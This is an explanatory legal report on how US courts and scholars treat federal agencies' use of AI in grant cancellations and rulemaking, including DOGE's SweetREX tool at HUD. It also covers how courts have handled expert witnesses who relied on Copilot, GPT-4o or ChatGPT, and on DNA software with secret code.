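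The government is also fighting other grant cases on grounds that could affect this one. *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026) reports that government lawyers told another appeals court in October that a dispute over nearly $2.7 billion in research grants was about contracts and belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (Guillén, 2026) reports that in August an appeals court ruled against a mass freeze but said agencies could not be forced to pay out the grants.

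In a case brought by University of California researchers, the Justice Department has argued that the First Amendment does not apply to competitively awarded grants, according to Law360's *DOJ Seeks To Beat UC Researchers' Challenge Of Grant Axings*. If the Second Circuit accepted that argument, the NEH plaintiffs would lose the ground that covers every cancelled grant regardless of who made the decision. On a related point, a Massachusetts judge has ruled that a standard termination clause does not let agencies drop grants that no longer match their priorities. The government asked her court to suspend that ruling during an appeal, according to Law360's *Feds Want Grant Ruling Foiling Priorities Stayed For Appeal*. None of these arguments depends on how officials chose which grants to cancel, so the Second Circuit could decide the NEH appeal without discussing ChatGPT.

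## Federal rules drafted or supported by AI

The judge in the NEH case did not have to decide whether an agency acts arbitrarily when it relies on an AI tool that makes mistakes. That question is likely to come up again in challenges to federal regulations. To make most rules, an agency must publish a proposal, take public comments, and issue a final rule with a statement that explains it and answers the significant comments. If someone sues, a court reviews that statement under the arbitrary-and-capricious test. Agency staff can take months to write these documents, which a language model can draft in minutes.

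### What agencies are using

The best-documented tool is SweetREX, which DOGE presented to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in the summer of 2025. It takes its name from a DOGE associate, Christopher Sweet. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA*, he was a third-year economics undergraduate, and the tool runs mainly on Google's Gemini model. Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, obtained the slides and instructions through freedom-of-information requests. As HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026) sets it out, the process has five steps:

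1. The software goes through HUD's regulations section by section and reports whether a statute requires each one. It also marks clauses to delete from the sections that stay.
2. Policy staff and lawyers review the results in a spreadsheet and record whether they agree.
3. The software drafts a proposed rule. It also drafts a "direct final rule", a faster route that the instructions reserve for changes unlikely to meet opposition.
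4. After the comment period, the software sorts the comments into groups of similar arguments, and the lawyers select the ones they want in the final rule.
5. Within a few minutes, the software emails them a draft of the final rule.

The instructions make deletion "the default case". An employee must write three or four sentences of explanation to keep a section that the software would delete, but only about one to delete a section it would keep. According to the slides for staff, the tool will cut the work from 30 hours per section to 1.2, and its "evidence-backed flags protect you in court".

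That promise is doubtful. After *Loper Bright*, judges would not defer to the software's finding that no statute requires a section. Even if the finding is correct, a statute may allow a rule without requiring it, and an agency that drops such a rule is making a policy choice it has to defend, as in *State Farm*. Some of the tool's criteria are also policy judgments, such as whether a regulation's costs appear to outweigh its benefits, and according to the slides, "complex economic impact" analysis was still a month or so away.

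It is unclear how much HUD used SweetREX. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, citing The Washington Post, reported in July 2025 that the tool had handled 1,083 HUD sections in under two weeks. A person familiar with the documents said they do not show whether HUD wrote or rescinded any rule on the tool's advice, according to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*. HUD's public list of its AI uses does not include SweetREX.

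Other departments are trying similar things. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) lists a Treasury tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft the documents for doing so, and a reported plan at the Department of Transportation to write proposed rules with Gemini. One supporter of that plan dismissed detailed justifications for rules as "word salad", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*.

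Sorting public comments is a more modest use of AI. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposal. Agencies have long paid contractors to sort comments. Cary Coglianese, who teaches regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the clippings by topic.

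Using AI to sort comments still carries a legal risk, because a court can strike down a rule if the agency failed to answer a significant comment. Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, points out that checking an AI summary of thousands of comments may mean reading them all. He suggests testing the tool on past rulemakings, whose comments staff have already read.

### The closest ruling so far

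As of early December 2026, no known ruling had addressed a notice-and-comment rule that an agency openly wrote with AI, or that challengers showed was written that way. The closest known ruling concerns grants. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that a federal judge found the Department of Health and Human Services had based its teen pregnancy policy on citations that do not exist. It adds that the department used the false citations where the law required evidence and it had none. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) attributes the citations to AI.

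The case only weakly suggests that judges are harder on AI, because the department would have had no more evidence if its staff had invented the studies themselves. It does suggest that AI errors will usually reach a court through faulty citations, since challengers can check a citation without knowing who or what wrote it. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright*, which favors using AI to find rules to cut, says a court could strike down a rule containing errors even if they were minor and easy to fix.

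### A rule that can do without its model

No court has ruled on a federal rule drafted or supported by AI. The most careful analysis, *Machine Rulemaking*, a 2025 student note in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies the arbitrary-and-capricious test to three hypothetical rules based on trained machine-learning models.

In one of them, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) trains a model to read company filings and flag companies likely to break SEC regulations. It flags an unusual number of companies that lend securities for short periods. SEC staff compare this pattern with past enforcement cases and with what they already know about such loans, and both support the finding. The SEC then requires these companies to disclose more.

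A court would review this rule like any other, because the SEC can justify it without mentioning the model. The model works like a tip from the public, which tells investigators where to look but is not the evidence. The one weakness a challenger might find is circular evidence. If the SEC had trained the model on its own enforcement cases, the model's results might only reflect which companies the SEC used to pursue, and those cases could not then confirm the results.

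### A pattern nobody can explain

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of harm from patients, doctors and manufacturers after it approves a drug. In the note's second example, the FDA trains a model on these reports to predict serious side effects, then runs it on hypothetical drugs. The model predicts that drugs taken by mouth, with a certain chemical structure and certain ingredients, are extremely likely to harm children. Nobody at the FDA knows why, and no past data support the finding, but the model predicted side effects very well in earlier tests. The FDA requires extra testing and disclosure for any drug with all three features.

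The agency cannot explain why these drugs would harm children, which is what the note calls a first-order reason. It can offer "second-order" data about the model: which reports staff trained it on, what they designed it to predict, how they built it, and how often it erred in tests. Coglianese and David Lehr have argued that this is enough. They argue that relying on the model is reasonable if the agency built it carefully and showed that it works, since courts have never required officials to show how their own minds work either.

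*Machine Rulemaking* agrees that this would probably satisfy the test but doubts that it would serve the test's purpose, which is to catch irrational decisions. The note gives several reasons:

- **Judges would have little to hold on to.** In a 2011 case about a declining population of beluga whales in Alaska, the government's model included variables such as deaths caused by killer whales. A judge could ask whether those were sensible. With a machine-learning model, she might have to decide whether engineers chose the right optimization algorithm.
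- **Careful design does not guarantee sensible results.** Amazon spent years on a model to pick the best job applicants from their resumes. Because most of the resumes came from men, the model marked down any that contained the word "women's". Amazon tried to correct this and eventually gave up. Its engineers noticed because the bias was obvious, but wrong predictions about unapproved drugs would be much harder to spot.
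- **Nobody can tell which factors counted.** If a statute tells the FDA to consider three factors, staff can feed the model data on all three. The model may still put 99.99% of its weight on two of them, or infer a factor that Congress ruled out.

A judge could also see a gap in the good test results without knowing any computer science. The results show that the model predicts side effects well for existing drugs, but the rule rests on a combination of features that the FDA could not find support for in its past data. The agency's best answer is that it has asked for more testing, which would supply the missing evidence, and has not banned anything. It can add that *State Farm* lets an agency act on thin evidence if it explains why it did not wait.

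Suppose, for comparison, that an experienced FDA reviewer believed the same three features were dangerous to children but had no data and could not say why. An agency that based a rule on her hunch would almost certainly lose in court. The model's prediction is no better explained, but it comes with a test record that few human hunches have. In this example, a court might accept an unexplained judgment from a model that it would refuse from a person, though more because of the test record than because the judgment came from software.

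The note also questions whether the FDA should get the extra deference that courts give to scientific predictions. That deference rests partly on agency expertise, but the FDA's expertise is in drugs, and the dispute would be about how to train a model. Although the FDA knows more about that than a judge does, a computer science professor who submits a comment may know more than the FDA, so the note argues that courts should require the agency to answer such comments properly.

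The other reason for a court to defer is uncertainty about the question itself, not about the tool. If an agency used AI to find the date of a patient's last medical appointment, the tool would be complex, but anyone could look up the right answer, so a court would have no special reason to defer.

### A model that sorts disability claims

The Social Security Administration (SSA) receives millions of disability claims a year, and people whose claims go to a hearing may wait from a few months to more than two years. In the note's remaining example, the agency trains a model on past claims and officials' decisions on them, then issues a rule that sends every new claim through the model. The model approves claims that are extremely likely to succeed and moves those very unlikely to succeed to the back of the line. In tests, it was as accurate as human officials on the claims it rated very likely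 or very unlikely to succeed.

This rule differs from the FDA's because the model keeps making decisions after the rule takes effect. The SSA could defend the rule with the test results and the time it would save, which should satisfy the arbitrary-and-capricious test, according to the note. The agency could also argue that courts would uphold an equivalent rule for people. If a rule told an experienced official to predict which claims would succeed, approve the strongest and postpone the weakest, nobody could guarantee that she would always decide sensibly, but courts routinely accept rules that give officials this much discretion.

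*Machine Rulemaking* replies that people are less likely to make serious mistakes. An official knows that a manager or an appeals body may ask her to explain herself. She also understands what disability benefits are for, so, unlike the model, she would notice something wrong if she were postponing only claimants called Daniel. Defenders of AI answer that people get tired, forget things and have prejudices. But since the SSA's model was trained on human decisions, it may reproduce those prejudices.

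The claim of equal accuracy depends on how the SSA measured accuracy. If it measured how often the model matched past decisions, a model that copied every official's mistakes would get a perfect score. A challenger could raise this problem in a comment, and the agency would have to answer it.

The main legal difficulty is that a court normally judges a rule on what the agency knew when it issued the rule, but a model may get worse later as claims change. The note proposes that agencies report every year on error rates and odd results, and that people be able to challenge an agency's decision to keep using a model. Congress could require this, but the note describes that as unlikely. Commenters could ask an agency to promise such reports or later petition it to repeal the rule, but courts review a refusal to repeal under a "highly deferential" standard. Due process may be a stronger basis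 for requiring continued checks. In Idaho, Judge Winmill ordered the state to test its care formula regularly, although nobody had challenged the formula under the APA.

### Whether judges will look behind the text

Many of the current predictions about what real courts will do come from a 2026 symposium on Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog. In *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, Jones and Ünel expect courts to treat AI-assisted rules like any others and judge them on their face. They think a judge is unlikely to ask how the agency used AI if the published reasons fit the evidence and answer the main comments. They expect a rule that ignores key evidence to fail whether or not AI helped write it.

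They allow for one exception. A judge who already distrusts an agency's reasons may rule against it after learning that AI helped write them, even if the AI alone would not have led her to. This exception matters more now that courts distrust the federal government more often. The AI's influence would be hard to detect, since the judge would probably write about the weak reasons. In Government Executive's report, Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labor federation's technology center, goes further. She predicts that heavy use of AI to cut regulations could bring more judicial scrutiny, because courts may be unable to tell how the agency reasoned.

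The best reply to Jones and Ünel is that judging a rule on its face rewards agencies for putting less thought into their rules. In *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida imagines HUD using AI to draft a proposal, sort the comments and answer them. The public would get unusually full and prompt replies, although perhaps nobody at HUD had read even the best comments to the end. An agency could also tell the software to "rebut and reject all critical comments". A junior employee given the same instruction might come to doubt it while writing, and might say so. Jones and Ünel answer that rulemaking already falls well short of the ideal. Agencies often decide on a rule before they invite comments, hire contractors to summarize the comments, and write the replies with possible lawsuits in mind.

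*Machine Rulemaking* quotes a more pessimistic 2020 article by David Engstrom and Daniel Ho. They wrote that judicial review of agencies' AI is "unlikely to yield systematic scrutiny" and that a new accountability structure is needed. They had looked at how the SEC and SSA used machine learning, and their prediction probably fits internal tools of that kind better than it fits rules. A company that an SEC model flags may never learn about the model, while a major rule usually has opponents who can afford experts, as EPA's ethylene oxide rule did.

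### Whether a person has to do the reasoning

*Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, by Ascher and Lewis, argues that the law already requires human thought, whatever the final text looks like. Because agencies must explain and defend the predictive models they use, the paper concludes that an agency relying on a language model must explain how it chose the model, prompted it and checked the results. The APA also lets an agency issue a rule only "after consideration of the relevant matter presented", and the D.C. Circuit has warned that an agency may break the law if it depends on "severely skewed" staff summaries of comments. Ascher and Lewis estimate that DOGE's plan left people about a hundredth of a second to review each comment.

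Ascher and Lewis's argument from existing law on models is the strongest of these, because courts have applied that law for decades. It helps challengers only where the agency relied on the model for something substantive and they know it. The argument from "consideration" is harder to win, because courts have long accepted explanations like those Elliott described at EPA, written by people who were almost never present for the decision. Ascher and Lewis also cite the rule against officials with an "unalterably closed mind", but concede that they know of nobody who has proved such a case. They add that agencies may never rubber-stamp AI drafts.

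Dooling, in *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, takes a stricter view. She argues that officials who owe the public reasons may not let anyone outside the agency, including a machine, write those reasons for them, because people often discover problems with a decision only when they try to write it down. "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking," she writes. For the same reason, she does not think editing an AI draft is enough. In her view, cabinet secretaries need not write rules themselves, since a rule is the work of the whole agency.

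Dooling and her critics disagree about whether a language model is more like a staff member or an outsider. Ascher compares models to junior employees, whose drafts managers must check thoroughly. On that view, an official may use an AI draft as she would use a young lawyer's. Dooling groups AI with lobbyists and contractors. The American rulings on outside consultants support Ascher's view. The Quebec judge who annulled an arbitrator's award accepted an argument close to Dooling's about writing, but the parties in that case had chosen a particular person to decide.

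The requirement that a human make the judgment is most explicit in government purchasing. The Federal Acquisition Regulation lets the official who awards a contract use other people's analyses, but requires the decision to represent her "independent judgment". Losing bidders can challenge the award under the same arbitrary-and-capricious test. Tillipman's *Abdicated Judgment* describes a hypothetical official who is short of time and adopts an AI tool's fifty-page evaluation because she sees no errors in it. The file would look more thorough than usual, but nobody in the government could explain why the winner's strengths justified its price.

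Tillipman also raises the best objection to her own concern, which is that *State Farm* does not require officials to record every mental step and that courts have let them rely on evaluation teams without repeating the analysis. She answers that an official can question a human evaluator and send the work back, but may not be able to do that with a commercial tool if the license hides how it weighs proposals. The tool's secrecy would matter much less if the official wrote their own comparison of the bids.

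### Whether the quality of the analysis decides it

In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, Coglianese emphasizes the quality of the analysis. He thinks an agency may lawfully use an AI tool even for important decisions if it can show that the tool works. He writes that an agency would almost certainly be acting arbitrarily if it refused to use a tool that had proved better than people. This would hold human judgment to the machine's standard, the reverse of what most critics fear.

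Coglianese does not think a chatbot's answer can support a rule on its own, and he compares an untested chatbot to a taxi driver with confident opinions about everything. When he asked ChatGPT whether EPA should tighten its limit for ozone in the air, it recommended lowering the limit from 70 parts per billion to 60 and gave plausible reasons. Agencies can test a tool that does the same task thousands of times, but EPA sets one national ozone limit, so there is no track record to check. EPA could not simply cite ChatGPT's answer, and its staff would still have to study the health evidence and compare the alternatives.

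One objection is that testing before use may miss later failures, as *Machine Rulemaking* argues about the SSA's model. Another is that many regulatory decisions have no correct answer to test against, because they involve choosing between values. Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, build their proposal around that second point. They want judges to look harder at an agency's use of AI in three situations:

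- Congress gave the agency a broad mandate that leaves it many value judgments.
- The AI did substantive work, such as drafting the rule or producing the analysis, and did not just find or summarize documents.
- The rule affects people's rights or safety.

Their example is a policy on where to house pregnant teenagers who arrive in the country without their parents. They think no AI system can weigh the competing interests in such a decision. Their proposal comes closest of any in the symposium to a separate, stricter standard for AI, but existing law gives it limited support. They acknowledge that courts usually defer more when Congress has given an agency broad authority. Under their proposal, judges would have to defer less because the agency used AI, and they would need to know which tasks the AI had done.

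Arvind Salem argues in *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence*, published in The Regulatory Review, that an agency that follows a commercial language model's advice may unknowingly rely on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. He points out that companies train these models partly on social media posts, including racist ones, and that licenses often keep the training data secret.

One objection is that officials read social media too. Courts have never struck down a rule because of what its author had once read. They look at the factors the agency relied on when it decided. Salem sees the parallel but thinks it fails, because courts have no choice but to tolerate hidden human motives, whereas an agency can choose not to use AI. Officials also swear an oath, and the law protects those who report wrongdoing. His argument would be much stronger with evidence that a prohibited factor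 had changed a particular result, as in Amazon's case. A challenger with access to the model could look for such evidence by running the same question with one detail changed.

### How anyone would find out

Most of these arguments depend on someone knowing that the agency used AI, which is hard to establish because of the limits on the administrative record and the presumption of regularity. Rodriguez (2025) reported in *Feds' Use Of AI In Permitting, Rulemaking Raises Concerns* that environmental lawyers were already struggling to learn how and when agencies use these tools. Jones and Ünel note that an executive order from Trump's first term directs agencies to disclose relevant information about their use of AI, but HUD's list shows how much an agency can leave out.

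The most promising disclosure duty comes from *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus*, a 1973 case about emission limits for cement plants. The D.C. Circuit held that an agency may not base a rule on data "known only to the agency". Later rulings require agencies to publish critical factual material, such as staff reports and technical studies, early enough for the public to comment on it.

In *Agencies, Not Courts, Should Develop Administrative Common Law for AI*, Crews works out what this would cover. If an agency used AI to sort comments, it would probably owe no disclosure, because the comments are already public and the D.C. Circuit has refused to make agencies explain their internal work on them. If the AI produced a forecast or suggested reasons to regulate, its output would resemble a staff report, which the agency might well have to publish. Courts would have to extend the doctrine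 to require disclosure of prompts and other inputs.

Crews warns that asking for such an extension could destroy the doctrine. The Supreme Court held in *Vermont Yankee* (1978), an earlier round of the nuclear waste litigation, that judges may not add procedures to those in the APA. Before joining the Supreme Court, Brett Kavanaugh wrote that *Portland Cement* "cannot be squared with the text" of the APA. Crews expects that today's judges would ask where the statute requires an agency to reveal its prompts.

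He would rather let agencies develop their own customs on disclosing AI use, which courts could later enforce. He cites the public comment period as a precedent. The APA does not set its length, but an advisory body recommended at least 30 days, agencies adopted the practice, and courts now generally treat it as the minimum. *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between*, the editors' closing essay in Notice & Comment, raises the questions of what happens while customs develop and what courts should do if agencies settle on bad habits. Agencies that gain from secrecy also have little reason to start disclosing their AI use.

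Agencies can also claim privilege. When HUD released the SweetREX slides, it withheld part of a slide describing more than 8,000 words of "prompt engineering", citing Exemption 5 of the Freedom of Information Act. That exemption covers internal documents, including pre-decision advice and drafts, that an agency would not have to hand over in a lawsuit. HUD can argue that a prompt is like an instruction to staff. Challengers can answer that the privilege generally protects opinions, not facts, so it should not cover a model's forecast that the agency relied on. In the NEH case, the plaintiffs got the prompt only after the judge found the official file plainly incomplete.

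If the agency withholds everything, challengers can still try to show that its stated reasons are not its real ones. The leading case is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census and said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Judges do not normally inquire into an official's state of mind, but they may after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior. Documents and testimony showed that Ross had wanted the question from the start and that his staff had looked for another department to request it.

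The Supreme Court held that the evidence could have supported adding the question, but it voted five to four to send the decision back because the stated reason was "contrived". It also said that an official may have a policy preference before studying the evidence, and may have additional, unstated reasons.

Ascher and Lewis think an agency that rubber-stamps an AI draft risks the same finding of pretext. The risk depends on the officials' actual reason for acting. If they wanted to repeal a housing rule because it was expensive, and a language model explained the expense well, the reason was real and the case does not help the challengers. If they had another reason and used the model to find a respectable one, the repeal would be as contrived as Ross's request, just as it would be if a lawyer had found the reason.

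The hard case is a repeal where nobody at the agency had a view and an official just accepted the software's default. The published reasons would not hide another motive, but a court could still find that the agency failed to consider the matter at all. Challengers would first need evidence strong enough to justify questioning officials, such as leaked instructions, a spreadsheet of unedited answers or a citation to a study that does not exist.

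## Expert witnesses who rely on AI

Someone who challenges a regulation may never learn whether the agency used AI to write it. This is easier to find out in an ordinary lawsuit, because each side can ask the other's experts under oath whether they used ChatGPT. Courts also don't give experts the presumption of regularity they give agencies.

### The gatekeeping test

Federal judges decide whether an expert may testify under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. A witness can qualify as an expert through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education, so a degree is not essential. The party offering the testimony must also show that four things are more likely true than not, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York lists in *Pikoulas v. Norma Precision, Inc.* (2025):

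- The expert's specialized knowledge will help the judge or jury understand the evidence or decide a fact.
- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It comes from reliable principles and methods.
- The expert has applied those principles and methods reliably to the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges deciding whether a method is reliable could ask whether anyone has tested it, whether other experts have reviewed and published it, how often it errs, what standards control its use, and whether the relevant field generally accepts it. The Court called the test flexible, so a method can fall short on some of these points and still pass. In a 1999 case, it added that experts must show "the same level of intellectual rigor" in court as in their normal work.

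New York and some other states use an older test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), under which the judge considers only whether experts in the field generally accept the method. If acceptance is in doubt, the judge can hold a "Frye hearing" to decide. A new AI tool with excellent test results could fail under *Frye* because few experts use it yet, while a federal judge could give more weight to its error rate.

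### A damages estimate checked with Copilot

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a case in the Surrogate's Court of Saratoga County, New York, Owen Weber accused his aunt Susan of mismanaging a trust that his father had set up for him. The trust owned a vacation property in the Bahamas, which she sold in 2022 for $485,000. Weber's expert, Charles Ranson, testified that she should have sold it in 2004 and invested the money. To estimate the loss, he assumed that $250,000 from a 2004 sale had gone into a Vanguard index fund.

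Judge Jonathan Schopf rejected this estimate for reasons unrelated to AI. The trust did not own the property until 2008, and Ranson's revised damages report left out the proceeds from the actual sale. Ranson also admitted that his industry's standard analysis required reviewing about 216 investment statements, and that he had skipped it because it cost too much. Schopf had already found that Susan Weber had not breached her duties, so he did not need a damages figure.

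He then turned to Ranson's use of Microsoft Copilot, a language-model chatbot, to cross-check the calculations. Ranson could not remember what he had typed, say what sources Copilot had used or explain how it arrived at an answer. Ranson insisted that people in his field generally accept such tools but could not name a publication that supported this.

Schopf himself asked Copilot, on a court computer, what $250,000 invested in the fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth at the end of January 2021, and it returned $949,070.97. On two other court computers, it returned $948,209.63 and slightly more than $951,000. Schopf acknowledged that the differences were small but thought that "the fact there are variations at all" cast doubt on Copilot's reliability as a source of evidence.

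The three answers differ by about 0.3%, which is trivial compared with starting the calculation more than three years too early. The experiment also tested Copilot's consistency but not its accuracy. Anyone can calculate the correct figure from the fund's past returns, but the opinion does not give it. Still, a spreadsheet would have returned the same number every time and let Ranson show the court each step.

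Schopf also asked Copilot whether it was accurate and reliable. It replied that users should have experts verify its answers, and he concluded from this that its developers knew it needed supervision. That is weak evidence, since a chatbot's description of itself does not measure its accuracy.

Schopf held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it, and that the court should normally hold a Frye hearing on it. He thought this might be the first such ruling, at least in New York's surrogate's courts. It is unclear whether his rule covers what Ranson did, because Schopf distinguished evidence that AI generates from documents that people prepare with its help, and Ranson said he had used Copilot only as a check. Other New York judges need not follow the ruling.

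### Invented articles in a declaration about deepfakes

*Kohls v. Ellison*, a January 2025 order by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, concerned a state law against using deepfakes to influence elections. Two people who thought the law violated their freedom of speech asked the court to block it while the case continued. Attorney General Keith Ellison defended the law with sworn declarations from two professors who study misinformation, Jeff Hancock of Stanford and Jevin West of the University of Washington.

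Hancock's declaration cited two academic articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. He had used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help draft the declaration and had not noticed that it had made up the sources. He normally checks citations in his academic articles with reference software, but he did not do so for the declaration.

Judge Laura Provinzino excluded Hancock's whole declaration because he had cited fake sources under penalty of perjury, which "shatters his credibility with this Court". She also declined to consider a corrected version. She accepted that he was qualified and had made an honest mistake, and she acknowledged that he might be right about the points in the declaration, all of which he stood by.

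She did not rule that Hancock's testimony would fail Rule 702 at trial. Judges apply the rules of evidence more loosely when deciding whether to block a law temporarily, so she considered only the experts' competence, personal knowledge and credibility.

Provinzino did not fault Hancock for using AI in his research. She was concerned about experts and lawyers who "abdicate their independent judgment" and accept ready-made answers. She suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked its output.

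The declaration from the other professor, West, allows a comparison with human work. The challengers called it conclusory and said it contradicted his 2020 book. Provinzino admitted it anyway, because experts may give a court general background and West might have changed his mind in four years. Both men were well-qualified academics offering the same kind of background, so the fake citations most likely explain the different results. Provinzino would hardly have been more lenient if Hancock had made up the articles himself.

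Another court allowed an expert, Dr. Sawyer, to testify even though he had also cited nonexistent sources after using an AI tool, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). The court held that his opinions otherwise rested on reliable scientific methods, but that the defense could cross-examine him about the citations and might recover some costs. A district judge later treated an appeal against this ruling as moot because she had already decided the case without a trial.

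The difference may be partly because juries normally decide whether to believe a witness, whereas Provinzino decided in *Kohls*. The type of testimony may matter too. A scientist who has done his own analysis can lose a few citations and still have an opinion to offer, but Hancock was mainly telling the court what research had found. *Kohls* therefore does not establish that one invented source always disqualifies an expert. In *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025), the lawyers Dyer, Karim and Park describe penalties ranging from a mild admonishment to exclusion of all the expert's opinions.

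Legal AI Governance's entry on *Kohls v. Ellison*, part of an online list of AI errors in court, records that a federal appeals court affirmed in February 2026. The entry does not specify whether the appeal concerned Hancock's declaration.

### A question to ChatGPT about an axe

In 2017 Joseph Ferlito bought a splitting maul, a heavy axe for splitting wood, from Harbor Freight Tools. Several months later, the head came off while he was hanging the maul up and injured his nose and left eye. He sued, claiming the design was defective. The company blamed misuse and pointed to a large crack in the handle.

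Ferlito's expert, Mark Lehnert, had no engineering degree but had designed power tools for decades and held more than a dozen patents. He thought the glue joining the hammer's head to its handle was too weak, and that a metal pin through both would have been safer. After finishing his report, he asked ChatGPT for the best way to attach a hammer head to a handle. Its answer matched his opinion, and he testified that he was "quite amazed".

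In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools USA, Inc.* (2025), Harbor Freight asked the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York to exclude an expert witness, Lehnert, partly because he had used ChatGPT. Judge Gary Brown allowed him to testify. Lehnert had asked ChatGPT only after writing his report, and his opinion came from decades of experience joining different materials. Brown saw little risk that the chatbot had affected Lehnert's judgment.

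Brown was also lenient about the rest of Lehnert's work. Lehnert had not tested his design, but Brown considered it sufficient that mauls with such a pin were already on sale. Lehnert had also cited no technical articles, which Brown left for cross-examination. But Brown warned Ferlito's lawyer about Lehnert's habit of overstating things, such as calling himself an engineer.

A matching answer from ChatGPT does little to show that Lehnert was correct, since nobody had tested how good its advice on tool design was. Brown did not discuss whether Lehnert may tell the jury about the match. Jurors might give the match more weight than it deserves.

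### Why the three experts fared differently

All three experts used a chatbot, but only Hancock's testimony failed because of it. Ranson and Lehnert both used theirs to check work they said they had done themselves. Ranson's estimate would have had the wrong dates and missing figures even without Copilot, and Lehnert's opinion would have been just as strong without ChatGPT. Hancock's sworn declaration included AI-generated text, some of which was false.

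The distinction between using AI to check an opinion and using it to form one is useful, but applying it depends on the expert's account of what happened. Brown relied on Lehnert's own testimony that he had asked ChatGPT after writing the report. A dated copy of the conversation would be better evidence, and an opposing lawyer can ask for one.

None of the three had based the core of an opinion on a tool he could not explain. *Statistics Tools Chart A Path For AI Use In Expert Testimony* (2025), an article by the consulting firm Secretariat, describes an expert who did. He used two AI-based tools to value patents by counting how often later patents cited them. He had a limited understanding of how the tools calculated their results, and the court held that his reliance on them did not meet Rule 702.

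### Assistants, software and experience

Experts used assistants and software long before chatbots. Ranson had a research assistant, whom Schopf mentioned only in a footnote about fees. Schopf did not ask what the assistant had done, what instructions Ranson had given, or whether two assistants would have produced the same figures. A lawyer could have asked Ranson these questions, but Schopf required advance disclosure of AI-generated evidence and not of an assistant's help.

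In criminal trials, courts can be stricter about experts' use of human help than AI help, because defendants have a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that letting a forensic expert repeat an absent analyst's findings can violate this right. Lower courts disagree about whether experts may rely on such findings without repeating them, and most seem to think they may not, according to a report by the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). The committee thinks the rule against hearsay (secondhand statements) probably does not apply to AI output, because nobody can cross-examine a program. A prosecutor might therefore find it easier to use a machine's analysis than an absent analyst's.

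Ordinary statistical software rarely causes trouble for experts in court. Secretariat notes that statistics have long met the *Daubert* standard, but that an expert must still choose the right method. The patent expert's failure fits this rule, because someone who doesn't know how a tool calculates its results cannot explain why it was the right choice.

Courts should also exclude opinions based on unexplained experience, because the official notes to Rule 702 require witnesses who rely mainly on experience to explain how it leads to their conclusion and why it is a sufficient basis. In practice, judges can be lenient, as Brown was with Lehnert. Rule 702 was amended in 2023 because many courts had been letting juries decide whether its requirements were met. Had a design program suggested the pin, Brown could still have pointed to the similar mauls on sale, but the program would have had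 no decades of experience for him to rely on and could not have been cross-examined.

### DNA software with secret code

Crime-scene samples often mix DNA from several people, and analysts may struggle to tell whose it is. A program called TrueAllele calculates how much more probable the mixture is if a suspect contributed to it than if a stranger did. Its developer, Cybergenetics, keeps the source code secret. Defendants in New York and New Jersey argued that they could not challenge the result without the code, and courts in the two states ruled differently.

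New York's highest court allowed the software in *People v. Wakefield* (2022), although the defense had not seen the code. Schopf explains in *Weber* that the trial judge had held a full Frye hearing, where experts described the mathematical formulas and the process, and that peer-reviewed articles supported the method. He contrasted this with Copilot, for which he had no such evidence.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered that the defense get access to the software's code, under conditions to protect the company's secrets, so that defense experts could prepare for the hearing on its reliability. The New Jersey judges thought a defendant should be able to look for errors inside the program, while the New York judges were satisfied with evidence about its method and performance.

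Tests of a program may miss a bug that affects only rare kinds of DNA mixture, which someone reading the code might find. But reading the code does not show how often the program is wrong on real samples. Ideally, a defendant would have both the code and the test results, and in a murder case, the burden of providing them seems small beside the risk of convicting the wrong person.

The New Jersey approach would help less with a large trained model, because nobody can read the model's learned numbers like ordinary code. Letting the defense run the model on samples with known answers would be more useful. The Houston judge relied on a case in which air traffic controllers had a similar right to test their own urine samples.

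When a human analyst interprets a DNA mixture, the defense can question her, ask for her notes and hire another expert to interpret the same data, but it cannot inspect her reasoning directly. *Pickett* therefore gave the defendant a kind of access that no court could order for a person, while *Wakefield* treated the software more like an established laboratory method.

### A proposed rule for AI without an expert

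Rule 702 covers experts who use AI, but it may not apply if a party presents AI output without an expert. For example, prosecutors might call someone who ran a facial recognition search but doesn't know how the system works. The committee wants to prevent parties from avoiding the reliability test this way.

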